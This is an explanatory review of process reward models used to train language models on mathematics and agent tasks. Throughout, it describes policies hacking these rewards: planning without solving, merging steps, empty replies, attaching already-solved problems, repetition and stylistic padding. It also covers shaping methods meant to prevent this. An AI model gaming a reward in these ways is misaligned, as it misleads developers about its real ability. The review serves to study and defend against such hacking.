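Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, slightly above the 56.5 of the best PRM in the benchmark's original comparison, so an unusually weak scorer doesn't explain the later failures. The team then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, one with step scores, one with verifiable rewards, and one with both. For the last, only about 800 of the problems had known answers. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. All runs with the PRM used the minimum form.

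| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Verifiable reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training on the PRM's scores alone worked about as well as training by checking every answer. Policies trained with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

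Most of the combined reward's lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it averaged 53.3%, comes from one benchmark, AMC23. The combination scored 82.5% on it, while each reward on its own scored 60.0%. PURE's AMC23 scores are all multiples of 2.5, as they would be on a test of 40 problems, so the difference may be nine questions. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0% for the combination, 45.4% for the PRM and 45.3% for the verifiable reward. For the two other policies, the combination still leads by about 2.5 points without AMC23.

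The choice between sum and minimum made a much bigger difference. With summed returns, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and adding verifiable rewards did not prevent the collapse. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Runs that used the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps with the same PRM and policy.

At step 270, however, the policy trained only on minimum-form step scores began to exploit them as well. Its PRM score kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this because they logged the answer checks without using them in training. The pattern appeared in all their runs that relied on the PRM alone, and they concluded that algorithmic changes could delay it but not prevent it. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) also compares PRM score with true accuracy to test for exploitation.

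The accuracy table doesn't show this collapse because it reports the best checkpoint from each run. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, so for the run that failed at step 270, they could report a version from before the failure. A developer who didn't check the answers would see only a rising PRM score and have no obvious reason to stop training.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later used PURE to compare PRMs trained with and without step labels, and it also ran into reward hacking. It had to evaluate some policies at the last checkpoint before hacking began. Two of the configurations with a conventionally supervised PRM produced no result because the policy exploited the PRM too quickly.

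It is unclear how closely a developer should approximate the minimum. In an additional test on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues report an average of 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1.0. They say this test used both rewards, but the T = 0.1 figures match their main results for the PRM alone on all five benchmarks, so one of the labels may be wrong.

Cheng and colleagues call summation the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, but their comparison supports only the narrower claim that summation made this PRM fail about ten times sooner. There is also an argument for keeping the sum. *VeriGate* (2026), which combines step scores with a verifier, credits each step with the PRM scores of the steps that follow, because single scores are noisy and miss what a step leads to. The later steps give extra evidence about whether a step was useful, since one that looks good may lead nowhere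 and a doubtful one may make the solution possible. This goes wrong in the constructed trace, where the thinking steps' own high scores outweigh the evidence from the failed solution.

### Thinking without solving, one giant step and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues sort the exploitation they saw into three kinds, each with its own cause. In the first, the policy writes about how to solve the problem but never solves it. In one example, the problem was to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The response has seven headed steps that propose identities, suggest relationships between the angles and end with a plan to add up the results, but it never calculates anything. The PRM scored this kind of planning higher than actual solution steps, and summing the step scores to get the return widened the gap.

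A similar failure appeared when *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave each sentence of a policy's reasoning +1 if it was faithful to the source text and −1 if it was not. The policy learned to write faithful sentences that added no information. The proposed fix treats a faithful sentence as redundant if it is too similar to an earlier one. Cheng and colleagues add that learning patterns that score well isn't always bad, since habits such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end can improve reasoning.

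In the second kind of exploitation, the policy writes its whole solution as one step. The training program split traces into steps at blank lines, so the policy could avoid a split by leaving them out. In one such trace, which the PRM scored as a single step, the policy tries to find the median to the base of an isosceles triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It misplaces the triangle's corners and answers √545 instead of 30.

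The cause was the baseline, the average step score of the other traces, which one version of PURE subtracted once for every step. Suppose a two-step trace and a twelve-step trace both have a total process reward of 0.5, and the average is 0.05. After the subtraction, the first ends up with 0.4 and the second with −0.1. As long as the average is positive, merging steps increases the reward. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by calculating the baseline over tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes, and dividing by the maximum length allowed.

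Policies respond the same way to direct penalties on the number of steps. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) penalised unnecessary steps to make reasoning more efficient. The policy first shortened its answers, as intended, but then began merging steps into single paragraphs. The remedy was to stop training once the answers stopped getting shorter.

In the third and most extreme kind, the policy replies "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or writes nothing. This was the most common kind in runs that used only the PRM, and it is what happened at step 270. Cheng and colleagues explain that a PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect that no solution follows. The minimum form probably encourages this hack, because a ten-step solution has ten chances to receive a low score and a one-step reply has only one.

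They suggested that a generative PRM might help, because it writes out its assessment in words and can read the whole answer before judging it. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a 14-billion-parameter PRM and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy learned new ways to exploit the PRM, such as attaching an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM then judged the attached problem and gave the answer a perfect score of 1.0, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. *ScalePRM* stopped this with format rules that allow only one final answer and no text after it.

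Their other two cases show how closely the behaviour follows the reward formula. One formula was

0.4 · (k/n) + 0.6 · y,

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the PRM marks as correct, and y is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. Take a rejected solution with one wrong step out of four. It earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the policy splits the three correct steps into nineteen small ones, the solution earns 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 without any improvement in the reasoning. The policy did learn to break simple operations into many small steps.

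Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, then gave each step the sum of its own reward and those of all later steps. Before normalisation, the first step of a correct five-step solution gets 1.0 and the last gets 0.2. If a correct solution is written as a single step, all of it gets 1.0, so the policy began writing its solutions as one step.

With the format rules in place, Rahman and colleagues' generative PRM raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for verifiable rewards. The reward in that run was only the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict. The PRM still checked each step before giving that verdict, but the policy received no separate step scores.

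### A collapse in five updates

Exploitation can also be sudden. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both rewards and doubled the weight of the step scores. Training went normally for about 360 steps. Wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but no answer that passed the check was highly repetitive or hit the length limit. At step 361, some passing answers were highly repetitive or hit the limit, and by step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Each training step updated the policy once, so the collapse took at most five updates.

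Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to repetitive answers that passed the answer check. This verifiable reward was meant to prevent such failures, but here it contributed to one, because it checked only the final result and gave full reward to traces full of repeated text. The PRM could in principle have given these traces low scores, but its training data contained none like them, and it scored them well.

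They tried to confirm the explanation by giving no reward to repetitive answers that passed the check. They detected repetition by looking for long stretches of identical text within a trace. This did not help much, and the policy switched to repeating itself in different words, which the detector missed. That plausibly explains why the fix failed, but the repetition may instead have been an early symptom of a policy that was already breaking down for some other reason.

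### Agents outside mathematics

Step scores can also guide agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, using at most 30 actions.

Choudhury trained the PRM on a version of soft Monte Carlo labels. The agent played 10,000 games, and the label for an action in a given situation was the average outcome of all the games in which the agent took that action in that situation. In the next stage, the agent proposed alternative responses for a turn, the PRM ranked them, and training made the preferred response more probable. A penalty kept the new policy close to the one that had played the games.

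The PRM's score and the agent's success rate rose together for the first 400 training steps. The success rate then fell from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's score on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury's evaluation sets contain 139 and 134 games, so a drop of this size is about 16 games.

This case also shows that summing step scores is not the only cause of reward hacking. The agent learned to exploit the PRM even though the training method compared two responses at a single turn and never added up PRM scores over a game. Choudhury says the usual causes are drift away from the PRM's training data and too little of that data. He had controlled for drift, so he suspected that 10,000 games were too few.

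He also looked for a way to detect the problem without measuring success directly, which is expensive. He trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once the agent began to exploit one of them. But all the scores rose together. The PRMs evidently shared the error, so their agreement was not evidence that the agent was improving.

A success rate can also fall for reasons other than exploitation. In another of Choudhury's runs, success dropped from 64% to 32% and then climbed back, which he attributes to noise in the PRM. Training a new PRM on games played by the latest policy allowed further progress, with success on unfamiliar games rising over three rounds from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%.

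Choudhury's method shares its name with a different paper, *AgentPRM* (2025), which trains its PRM to capture the progress from one step to the next. The paper reports that reinforcement learning was steadier with this PRM than with other reward models in two simulated environments, BabyAI and TextCraft. This is encouraging, but PURE's minimum-form run was also steady for more than 200 steps before it failed.

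A recent example from video editing is easier to interpret. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a judge model scored each turn of an editing agent's work, and training combined these scores with a reward for the finished video. The step scores encouraged useful habits such as inspecting the footage, reasoning and reflecting on earlier choices. After update 30, the step scores kept rising but the results got worse, because the agent used so many of its limited turns on these habits that it often had none left to finish the job. It ran out of turns in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained only on the outcome, and scored lower than that agent on all but one type of task.

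The researchers then reduced the weight of the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, after which only the finished video counted. This reduced the exploitation, and the agent kept the habits that the step scores had taught it. It reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than the agent that still received rewards for doing so.

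## Can step rewards be added without changing which answers score best?

Reinforcement learning researchers had the same problem long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point, because part of every circle led towards the goal.

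Klassen (2016) works through a simpler route in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns an extra 3. One move forward and one move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that finishes. If each move back loses an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

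### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Every policy that was optimal without the extra reward is still optimal with it, and no other policy becomes optimal. This method is known as potential-based shaping. For a language model, a state is the problem plus the steps so far, and the potential could be a PRM's estimate of the chance of success.

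The extra rewards have no effect on the ranking because they cancel. Over a trace that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_n, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_{n−1})] = γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that, for tasks that end, the designer must set the potential of every end state to zero. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the problem itself, so every trace for the same problem gets the same total.

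Suppose γ = 1 and the PRM puts the chance of success at 0.3 before the first step. In one trace the estimate rises to 0.6, falls to 0.2 and is set to zero at the end, which gives extra rewards of +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. In another trace the PRM wrongly raises its estimate to 0.9 and then 0.95 before it is set to zero, which gives +0.6, +0.05 and −0.95. Both sets of rewards sum to −0.3, so the PRM's mistake can't change which trace earns more. The guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training, so a developer could keep improving the PRM.

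The extra rewards can still speed up learning. With γ = 1, the extra rewards from state s onwards sum to −Φ(s), so a step taken in s has a return of C − Φ(s), where C is the reward for the answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and the trace succeeds, a step gets a return of 0.8 from a state rated at 0.2, but only 0.1 from a state rated at 0.9. The policy therefore learns more from unexpected results. But Φ(s) is the same whichever step the policy takes next, so on average it doesn't favour one step over another.

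### Why raw PRM scores don't cancel

Raw PRM scores add different amounts to different traces. If a right answer is worth 1 and its four steps score +1, −1, +1 and −1, its total is 1. A wrong answer worth 0 whose five steps all score +1 has a total of 5. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that doesn't have their form may make a worse policy optimal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt earns most.

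The progress reward of Setlur and colleagues is closer to the safe form because it is the difference between two chances of success. Without discounting, these differences sum to the final chance of success minus the starting one. If an answer check sets the final value to 1 or 0, the sum adds a second copy of the answer reward, and right answers still score higher than wrong ones. But if a learned model sets the final value, a wrong answer keeps the extra credit whenever its estimate is too high.

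### A test on 84,000 traces

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, checked how often step rewards change which answer scores best. They used the VersaPRM dataset, which has about 84,000 traces for 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. Each step is labelled +1 or −1, and each trace is marked right or wrong. For every question, they added each trace's step labels to its answer reward and found the trace with the highest total.

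In their table, a false positive is a wrong answer with the highest total for its question, and a false negative is a right answer with a total below the highest. All figures are percentages of the whole dataset.

| Step rewards | Right, highest total | Right, lower total (false negative) | Wrong, highest total (false positive) | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
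| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtracted | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With the original labels, about 30% of the traces with the highest total for their question were wrong. These wrong traces made up 3.2% of all traces, a share that is small because only 10.6% of all traces had the highest total. The 44.8% figure overstates the problem because it includes right answers that lost only to another right answer, and preferring one right answer to another does little harm.

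The Delta row is also easy to misread, because the rise from 3.2% to 13.5% doesn't establish that Delta is easier to exploit than the raw labels. If Forbes and colleagues applied the rule as Gao and colleagues define it, a trace's total is the label of its first step plus the answer reward. A right answer then gets 2 or 0, and a wrong answer gets 1 or −1. If most first steps are labelled good, nearly all right answers tie at 2, which would explain the 0.6%. A wrong answer can score highest only if no right answer to that question starts with a step labelled good. This would include questions with no right answers in the data, where every wrong answer with a good first step would tie for the highest total.

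The size of the answer reward also matters. Gao and colleagues gave 5 points for a correct answer, which was enough that no wrong answer could score higher than a right one under Delta.

Forbes and colleagues conclude that their two methods, in the last two rows, prevent reward hacking in practice as well as in theory. But this test re-ranks a fixed dataset and trains no policy that could look for new ways to raise its score. The zeros also follow from the algebra of the two methods, so they would appear on any dataset with the same kind of rewards.

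### Subtracting the mean

The simpler method subtracts a trace's mean step reward from each of its steps. If the n steps of a trace have rewards F₁, …, F_n with mean F̄, the new rewards are

F′_t = F_t − F̄.

The adjusted step rewards sum to (F₁ + … + F_n) − nF̄ = 0, because nF̄ is the sum of the original rewards. Each trace's total is then just its answer reward. In the pair above, the right answer's step scores already have a mean of 0, so they don't change. The wrong answer's five scores are all 1, so subtracting their mean makes them all 0. The right answer now has a total of 1 and the wrong answer has a total of 0. Dividing the scores by the number of steps instead would give both traces a total of 1.

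The drawback is that the PRM can now only move credit between steps in the same trace, so it can't rank two wrong answers or two right ones. A wrong answer with a single slip in the last line gets the same total as one that is nonsense throughout. This is a serious limitation on hard problems, where all the sampled answers may be wrong and the answer check gives the policy nothing to learn from. A right answer that depends on an invalid step also gets the same total as a soundly reasoned one, although catching such answers was one of the original reasons for scoring steps.

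Another difficulty arises if the training algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it, as is standard. In the constructed example below, two traces share their first four steps, which each score 0.5. One then reaches the right answer in a single step, while the other has five more highly rated steps that lead to a wrong answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from step 5 onwards | 0.5 | 1.0 five times |
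| Mean score of the trace | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| New reward for each of steps 1 to 4 | 0 | −0.28 |
| New reward for each later step | 0 | +0.22 |
| Answer reward | 1 | 0 |
| Total for the whole trace | 1 | 0 |
| Return from step 5 | 1 | 1.11 |

The whole-trace totals are in the correct order, but the return from step 5 is higher for the wrong answer. The five high scores raise the mean, and the method subtracts that mean from all nine steps, so part of the increase is subtracted from the four earlier steps, which the policy has already written. At step 5, training would therefore favour the wrong continuation. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the amount it subtracts at step 5 depends only on the steps already written.

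An algorithm that instead credits every step with the whole trace's total reward would avoid the problem too, but then the PRM would have no effect. *TACO* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, acknowledges a similar gap. Its step reward is the change in the correctness of the model's answer from before a tool call to after it, which has the potential-based form. But the training algorithm applies this reward to whole traces and rescales it within groups, so the paper presents the theorem as an argument for the design, not as a guarantee for the full training process.

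### Changing only the rewards that would alter the winner

The second method from Forbes and colleagues is a version of action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduced for reinforcement learning in general. It compares a trace's PRM total with a reference, which is the highest PRM total the agent has obtained from the same point, or 0 if that highest total is negative. If a right answer's PRM total is below the reference, the method raises it to the reference. If a wrong answer's PRM total exceeds the reference by more than 1 point, the reward for a right answer, the method cuts it to just below the reference plus 1.

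Suppose the reference is 2. In the pair above, the right answer's total rises from 1 to 3, and the wrong answer's falls from 5 to slightly less than 3. Wrong answers whose totals are already low enough keep their original scores, so the PRM can still rank them against each other. But the margin between a right answer and a wrong one may be tiny. Even a tiny margin determines which answer is optimal, but it might have little effect on a policy that learns from a limited number of noisy samples.

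### What the guarantees leave open

All these guarantees define success by the answer reward. If the answer check accepts a lucky guess or a trace full of repeated text, as it did in the sudden collapse Cheng and colleagues saw, the guarantees apply to that output too.

The guarantees also concern the optimal policy, and training may stop far from it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn a value for each action, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as different starting values. A bad potential is therefore like a bad first guess, which enough learning can correct. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of shaping depends on these starting values and on the size of the task's own rewards. Even adding a constant to the potential can change how quickly an agent learns.

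Developers can also let step rewards influence early training and then remove them. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes an earlier algorithm that gradually shrinks the added rewards so that, by the end of training, they no longer affect the optimal policy. The researchers who trained the video-editing agent did much the same by reducing the weight of the agent's step scores to zero.

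### Evidence from trained policies

*ExpRL* (2026) compared three ways of centring step scores in training. A judge model scored partial traces against a reference solution, and the reward for each step was its score relative to the final outcome, the change in score from the previous step, or its score centred within the trace. All three gave broadly similar results when the policy had several attempts at each problem. This may not hold for an ordinary PRM, which is probably easier to fool than a judge with a reference solution.

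Other researchers give up the strict guarantee so that the PRM can still help with wrong answers. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to find the first error in a wrong trace. It rewards the steps before the error, penalises those after it, and reports better results than with answer rewards alone or earlier PRM methods. The policy gains less from pushing PRM scores ever higher, but it is still rewarded for good beginnings that lead to wrong answers.

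In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) centre the PRM scores across traces. For each problem, they subtract the wrong answers' average score from each wrong answer's score, while right answers keep their full scores. For example, a well-written but wrong solution to a maximisation problem scored 0.736 and the wrong answers averaged 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093.

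A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with this method on difficult MATH problems, solved 74.9% of 500 MATH test problems. A model trained only on answer rewards solved 69.7%, even though it sampled twice as many traces per problem. On AMC 2023, the first model scored 59.0% and the second 52.0%. Centring may not explain the whole gain, because the method also lowers a trace's score if its step scores fluctuate sharply. On AIME 2024, a version without centring did equally well.

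This method limits how far the PRM can override the answer check. When the sampled answers to a problem include both right and wrong ones, the rescaled answer rewards put them at least 2 points apart. PRM scores lie between 0 and 1, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one if the weight on the PRM is below 2. But when every sampled answer is wrong, the answer reward is zero for all of them and only the PRM scores determine which traces are reinforced, so the policy can still learn to write whatever the PRM overrates.

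## Do process reward models check logic or recognise its usual appearance?

A PRM's score for a step could depend on whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, or on features that sound solutions usually have, such as a familiar layout or words like "therefore". If the PRM overrates those features, a policy could learn to produce them to raise its reward. Sound solutions mostly have these features too, so it is hard to tell from ordinary traces which the score depends on. Researchers therefore edit traces and see how the score changes. If the PRM checks logic, changing only the wording should not change the score, and breaking the logic while keeping the text fluent should lower it.

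### Eight edits to finished traces

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues took this approach in *Reward Under Attack*. They used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways and released the results as PRM-BiasBench. Four types of edit preserve the reasoning while rephrasing a step, making it wordier, shortening it, or reordering the statements within it. The other four disrupt the reasoning or its connection to the problem. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers inspected every case where the score changed by more than 0.5.

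In one example, the question is how far Jeff walks if he goes to work, 3 miles away, and back five times a week. The number edit changes the distance to 8 miles, but the trace still uses 3. The swap pairs the same trace with a question about the length of a red rope. In another example, the edit inserts an assumption, unsupported by the problem, that a and b are both greater than 20.

The test used two PRMs with 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues released, was trained to find the first wrong step, so Tiwari and colleagues scored each trace by its lowest step score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of success, so they used its last score. The table shows the average change after each edit.

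| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording moved the average score by less than 0.05, so neither PRM shows the preference for long answers that researchers have often found in ORMs. Changing the numbers in the question lowered both PRMs' scores by a large amount. This edit leaves the trace unchanged, so the drop must come from comparing the trace with the question.

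The score drops varied widely around these averages. After an unfounded assumption, the Qwen PRM's score fell by almost a full point on many traces and barely fell on many others. The Skywork PRM's average drop was small partly because it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which an assumption that no later step uses may not reduce. A PRM that judges correctness should still lower its score. The Skywork PRM's scores may also have started lower, which would leave them less room to fall.

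*Reward Under Attack* reports contradictory results for swapped questions. According to the main text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises them, with most reward changes near −0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely misses them. But in the summary table, the Qwen PRM's reward falls more on average, by 0.32 compared with 0.20 for the Skywork PRM. Most changes being near −0.8 is also hard to reconcile with the Skywork PRM's average change of −0.20 and standard deviation of 0.25. Either the text or the table is probably wrong, so this experiment doesn't show which PRM is better at detecting a mismatched question.

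### How much does the question matter?

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or swapped the question, then used the reward models' scores for best-of-N selection. They tested two Skywork PRMs on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and a PRM and an ORM built on Llama 3.1 on answers from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

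| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama PRM, 8B, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama ORM, 8B, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

(For the 7B Skywork PRM with swapped questions, the paper prints 64.7%, but its four benchmark results average 64.5%.)

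When scoring solutions without the question, the 7B Skywork PRM kept almost all of its 3-point advantage over no selection, and the Llama PRM kept about three quarters of its 8-point advantage. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that researchers have overstated how much these models understand the problem.

Removing the question is a weak test of understanding, because a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and makes its goal clear, and a person could also find a faulty multiplication without seeing the question. Swapping the questions is more informative. A reward model that ignored the question would choose equally well whichever question came with the trace, but three of the four models lost all or nearly all of their advantage, so they evidently compare the trace with the question when they have one. This also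 suggests that the 7B Skywork PRM responds to a swap, although best-of-N depends only on how the traces rank, so it doesn't measure how far the scores fell.

The Llama PRM's accuracy also fell, to 29.7%, when the researchers removed the second half of each solution. This was lower than when they removed the question. In a separate test of the 1.5B Skywork PRM, its raw scores changed most when the researchers cut every step and left only the final answer. The Skywork PRM therefore relies heavily on the written steps, but we can't tell from these cuts whether it follows their logic or expects a solution to look a certain way.

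### Adding and moving steps

The rewording edits in PRM-BiasBench do not change the sequence of steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed the sequence but kept the final answer the same. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems and to plant an error midway through half of them. After filtering, 4,687 traces remained.

One edit inserts restatements, such as "Let me restate what we have so far." Another reorders steps that don't depend on each other. For example, if a trace calculates a = 2 × 3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, and then a + b = 10, the first two steps can be swapped without affecting the result. The last edit starts each step with a confident phrase such as "Clearly" or "By definition".

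For each edit, they measured how many traces gained more than 10% in score and how far the correlation between the score and whether the answer was correct fell. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that it has no linear relationship with correctness.

| PRM | Correlation before edits | Drop after restatements | Drop after reordering | Scores inflated by restatements | Scores inflated by reordering | Scores inflated by confident phrases |
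|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The structure of a trace apparently matters much more than its tone. Confident phrases never lowered the correlation by more than 0.020, whereas reordering lowered Math-Shepherd's by 0.152, about two fifths of its original value. Neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect of the restatements. The RLHFlow PRM looks robust only because its scores were so weakly correlated with correctness before the traces were changed.

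Shihab and colleagues used the mean step score for every PRM, so adding restatements that score above a trace's average raises that average. The Qwen PRM is meant for finding the first error, so Tiwari and colleagues used its minimum step score instead. Its 47.6% figure may therefore overstate the problem in normal use. The inflation rates also include correct traces, which deserve high scores, and they are based on relative changes, so a rise from 0.050 to 0.056 counts as inflation. The Skywork PRM in the table is listed as having 8 billion parameters, while the other studies used versions with 1.5 and 7 billion, so the results may not be comparable.

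Some of the reordered traces may have been worse than the originals. Three annotators checked 500 edited traces and found that 11.3% of the reorderings were invalid. The researchers removed only 313 of the original 5,000 traces in total, so invalid reorderings probably remained among the unchecked traces. A PRM would be right to give a lower score to a trace that uses a variable before defining it. Invalid reorderings could therefore explain part of the drop in correlation, but not why nearly a third of Math-Shepherd's scores rose.

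The inflated scores are also hard to spot. Shihab and colleagues tried to flag edited traces by looking for scores that were unusual compared with those of 1,000 unedited traces. This caught none of them, because the edited traces' scores stayed within the normal range.

### What training finds

Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether optimisation would find weaknesses in PRMs, because an edit can reveal one that no policy would come across. They first searched for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. On problems not used in the search, the text they found badly inflated the scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. It raised those of the 7-billion-parameter version slightly and those of the Qwen PRM not at all. The search used eight traces and the test another eight, so only the large effect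 on the small PRM is convincing.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was then trained as the policy on the 2024 AIME problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. In the run with the 1.5B Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 as the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%, about one problem in thirty.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." PURE's policies ended up giving similarly empty replies. A sentence with no mathematics in it contains no mathematical error, so a PRM that looks for the first wrong step has nothing to penalise. A score of 1.0 is arguably correct for that step. The failure comes from using an error detector as the whole reward, since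 it gives an empty reply the same score as a perfect solution.

The run with the Skywork PRM is harder to explain because its policy did write solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

| Traces | Average Skywork PRM score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
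| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the average from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the solutions lowered it by 0.169 to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on how the policy phrased them.

The remaining 57% persisted after rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed during training, so the policy may have learned to include mathematical content that the PRM scores too highly. The 43% is also uncertain, because the comparison had no reworded traces from the untrained policy. If rewording alone lowers this PRM's scores, some of the 0.169 is unrelated to training. In the earlier test, rephrasing lowered the Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, but that test used the 7B version.

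If the small PRM is equally insensitive to rewording on ordinary traces, the two results together show that a PRM can pass a test for stylistic bias on such traces and still have a bias that training exposes, because training moves the policy towards the unusual phrasings that score best.

### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" and don't really verify reasoning. Their results support a weaker claim. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the trace just as fluent, yet it lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85. The model also penalised many of the unfounded assumptions. In the abstract of an earlier version, they write more cautiously that PRMs can overlook logical errors when a solution keeps its fluent structure.

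The training runs were also an unusually hard test, because the 1.5-billion-parameter policy started out with almost no correct AIME solutions to reinforce. Even a perfect PRM might not have raised its accuracy, so the low accuracy is weak evidence that training on PRM scores can't improve reasoning. The high rewards are much better evidence of a fault in the PRM, since one that checked the logic would have kept giving wrong solutions low scores, however little the policy learned. But this evidence comes from the smaller Skywork PRM, which was by far the easiest to fool with optimised text.

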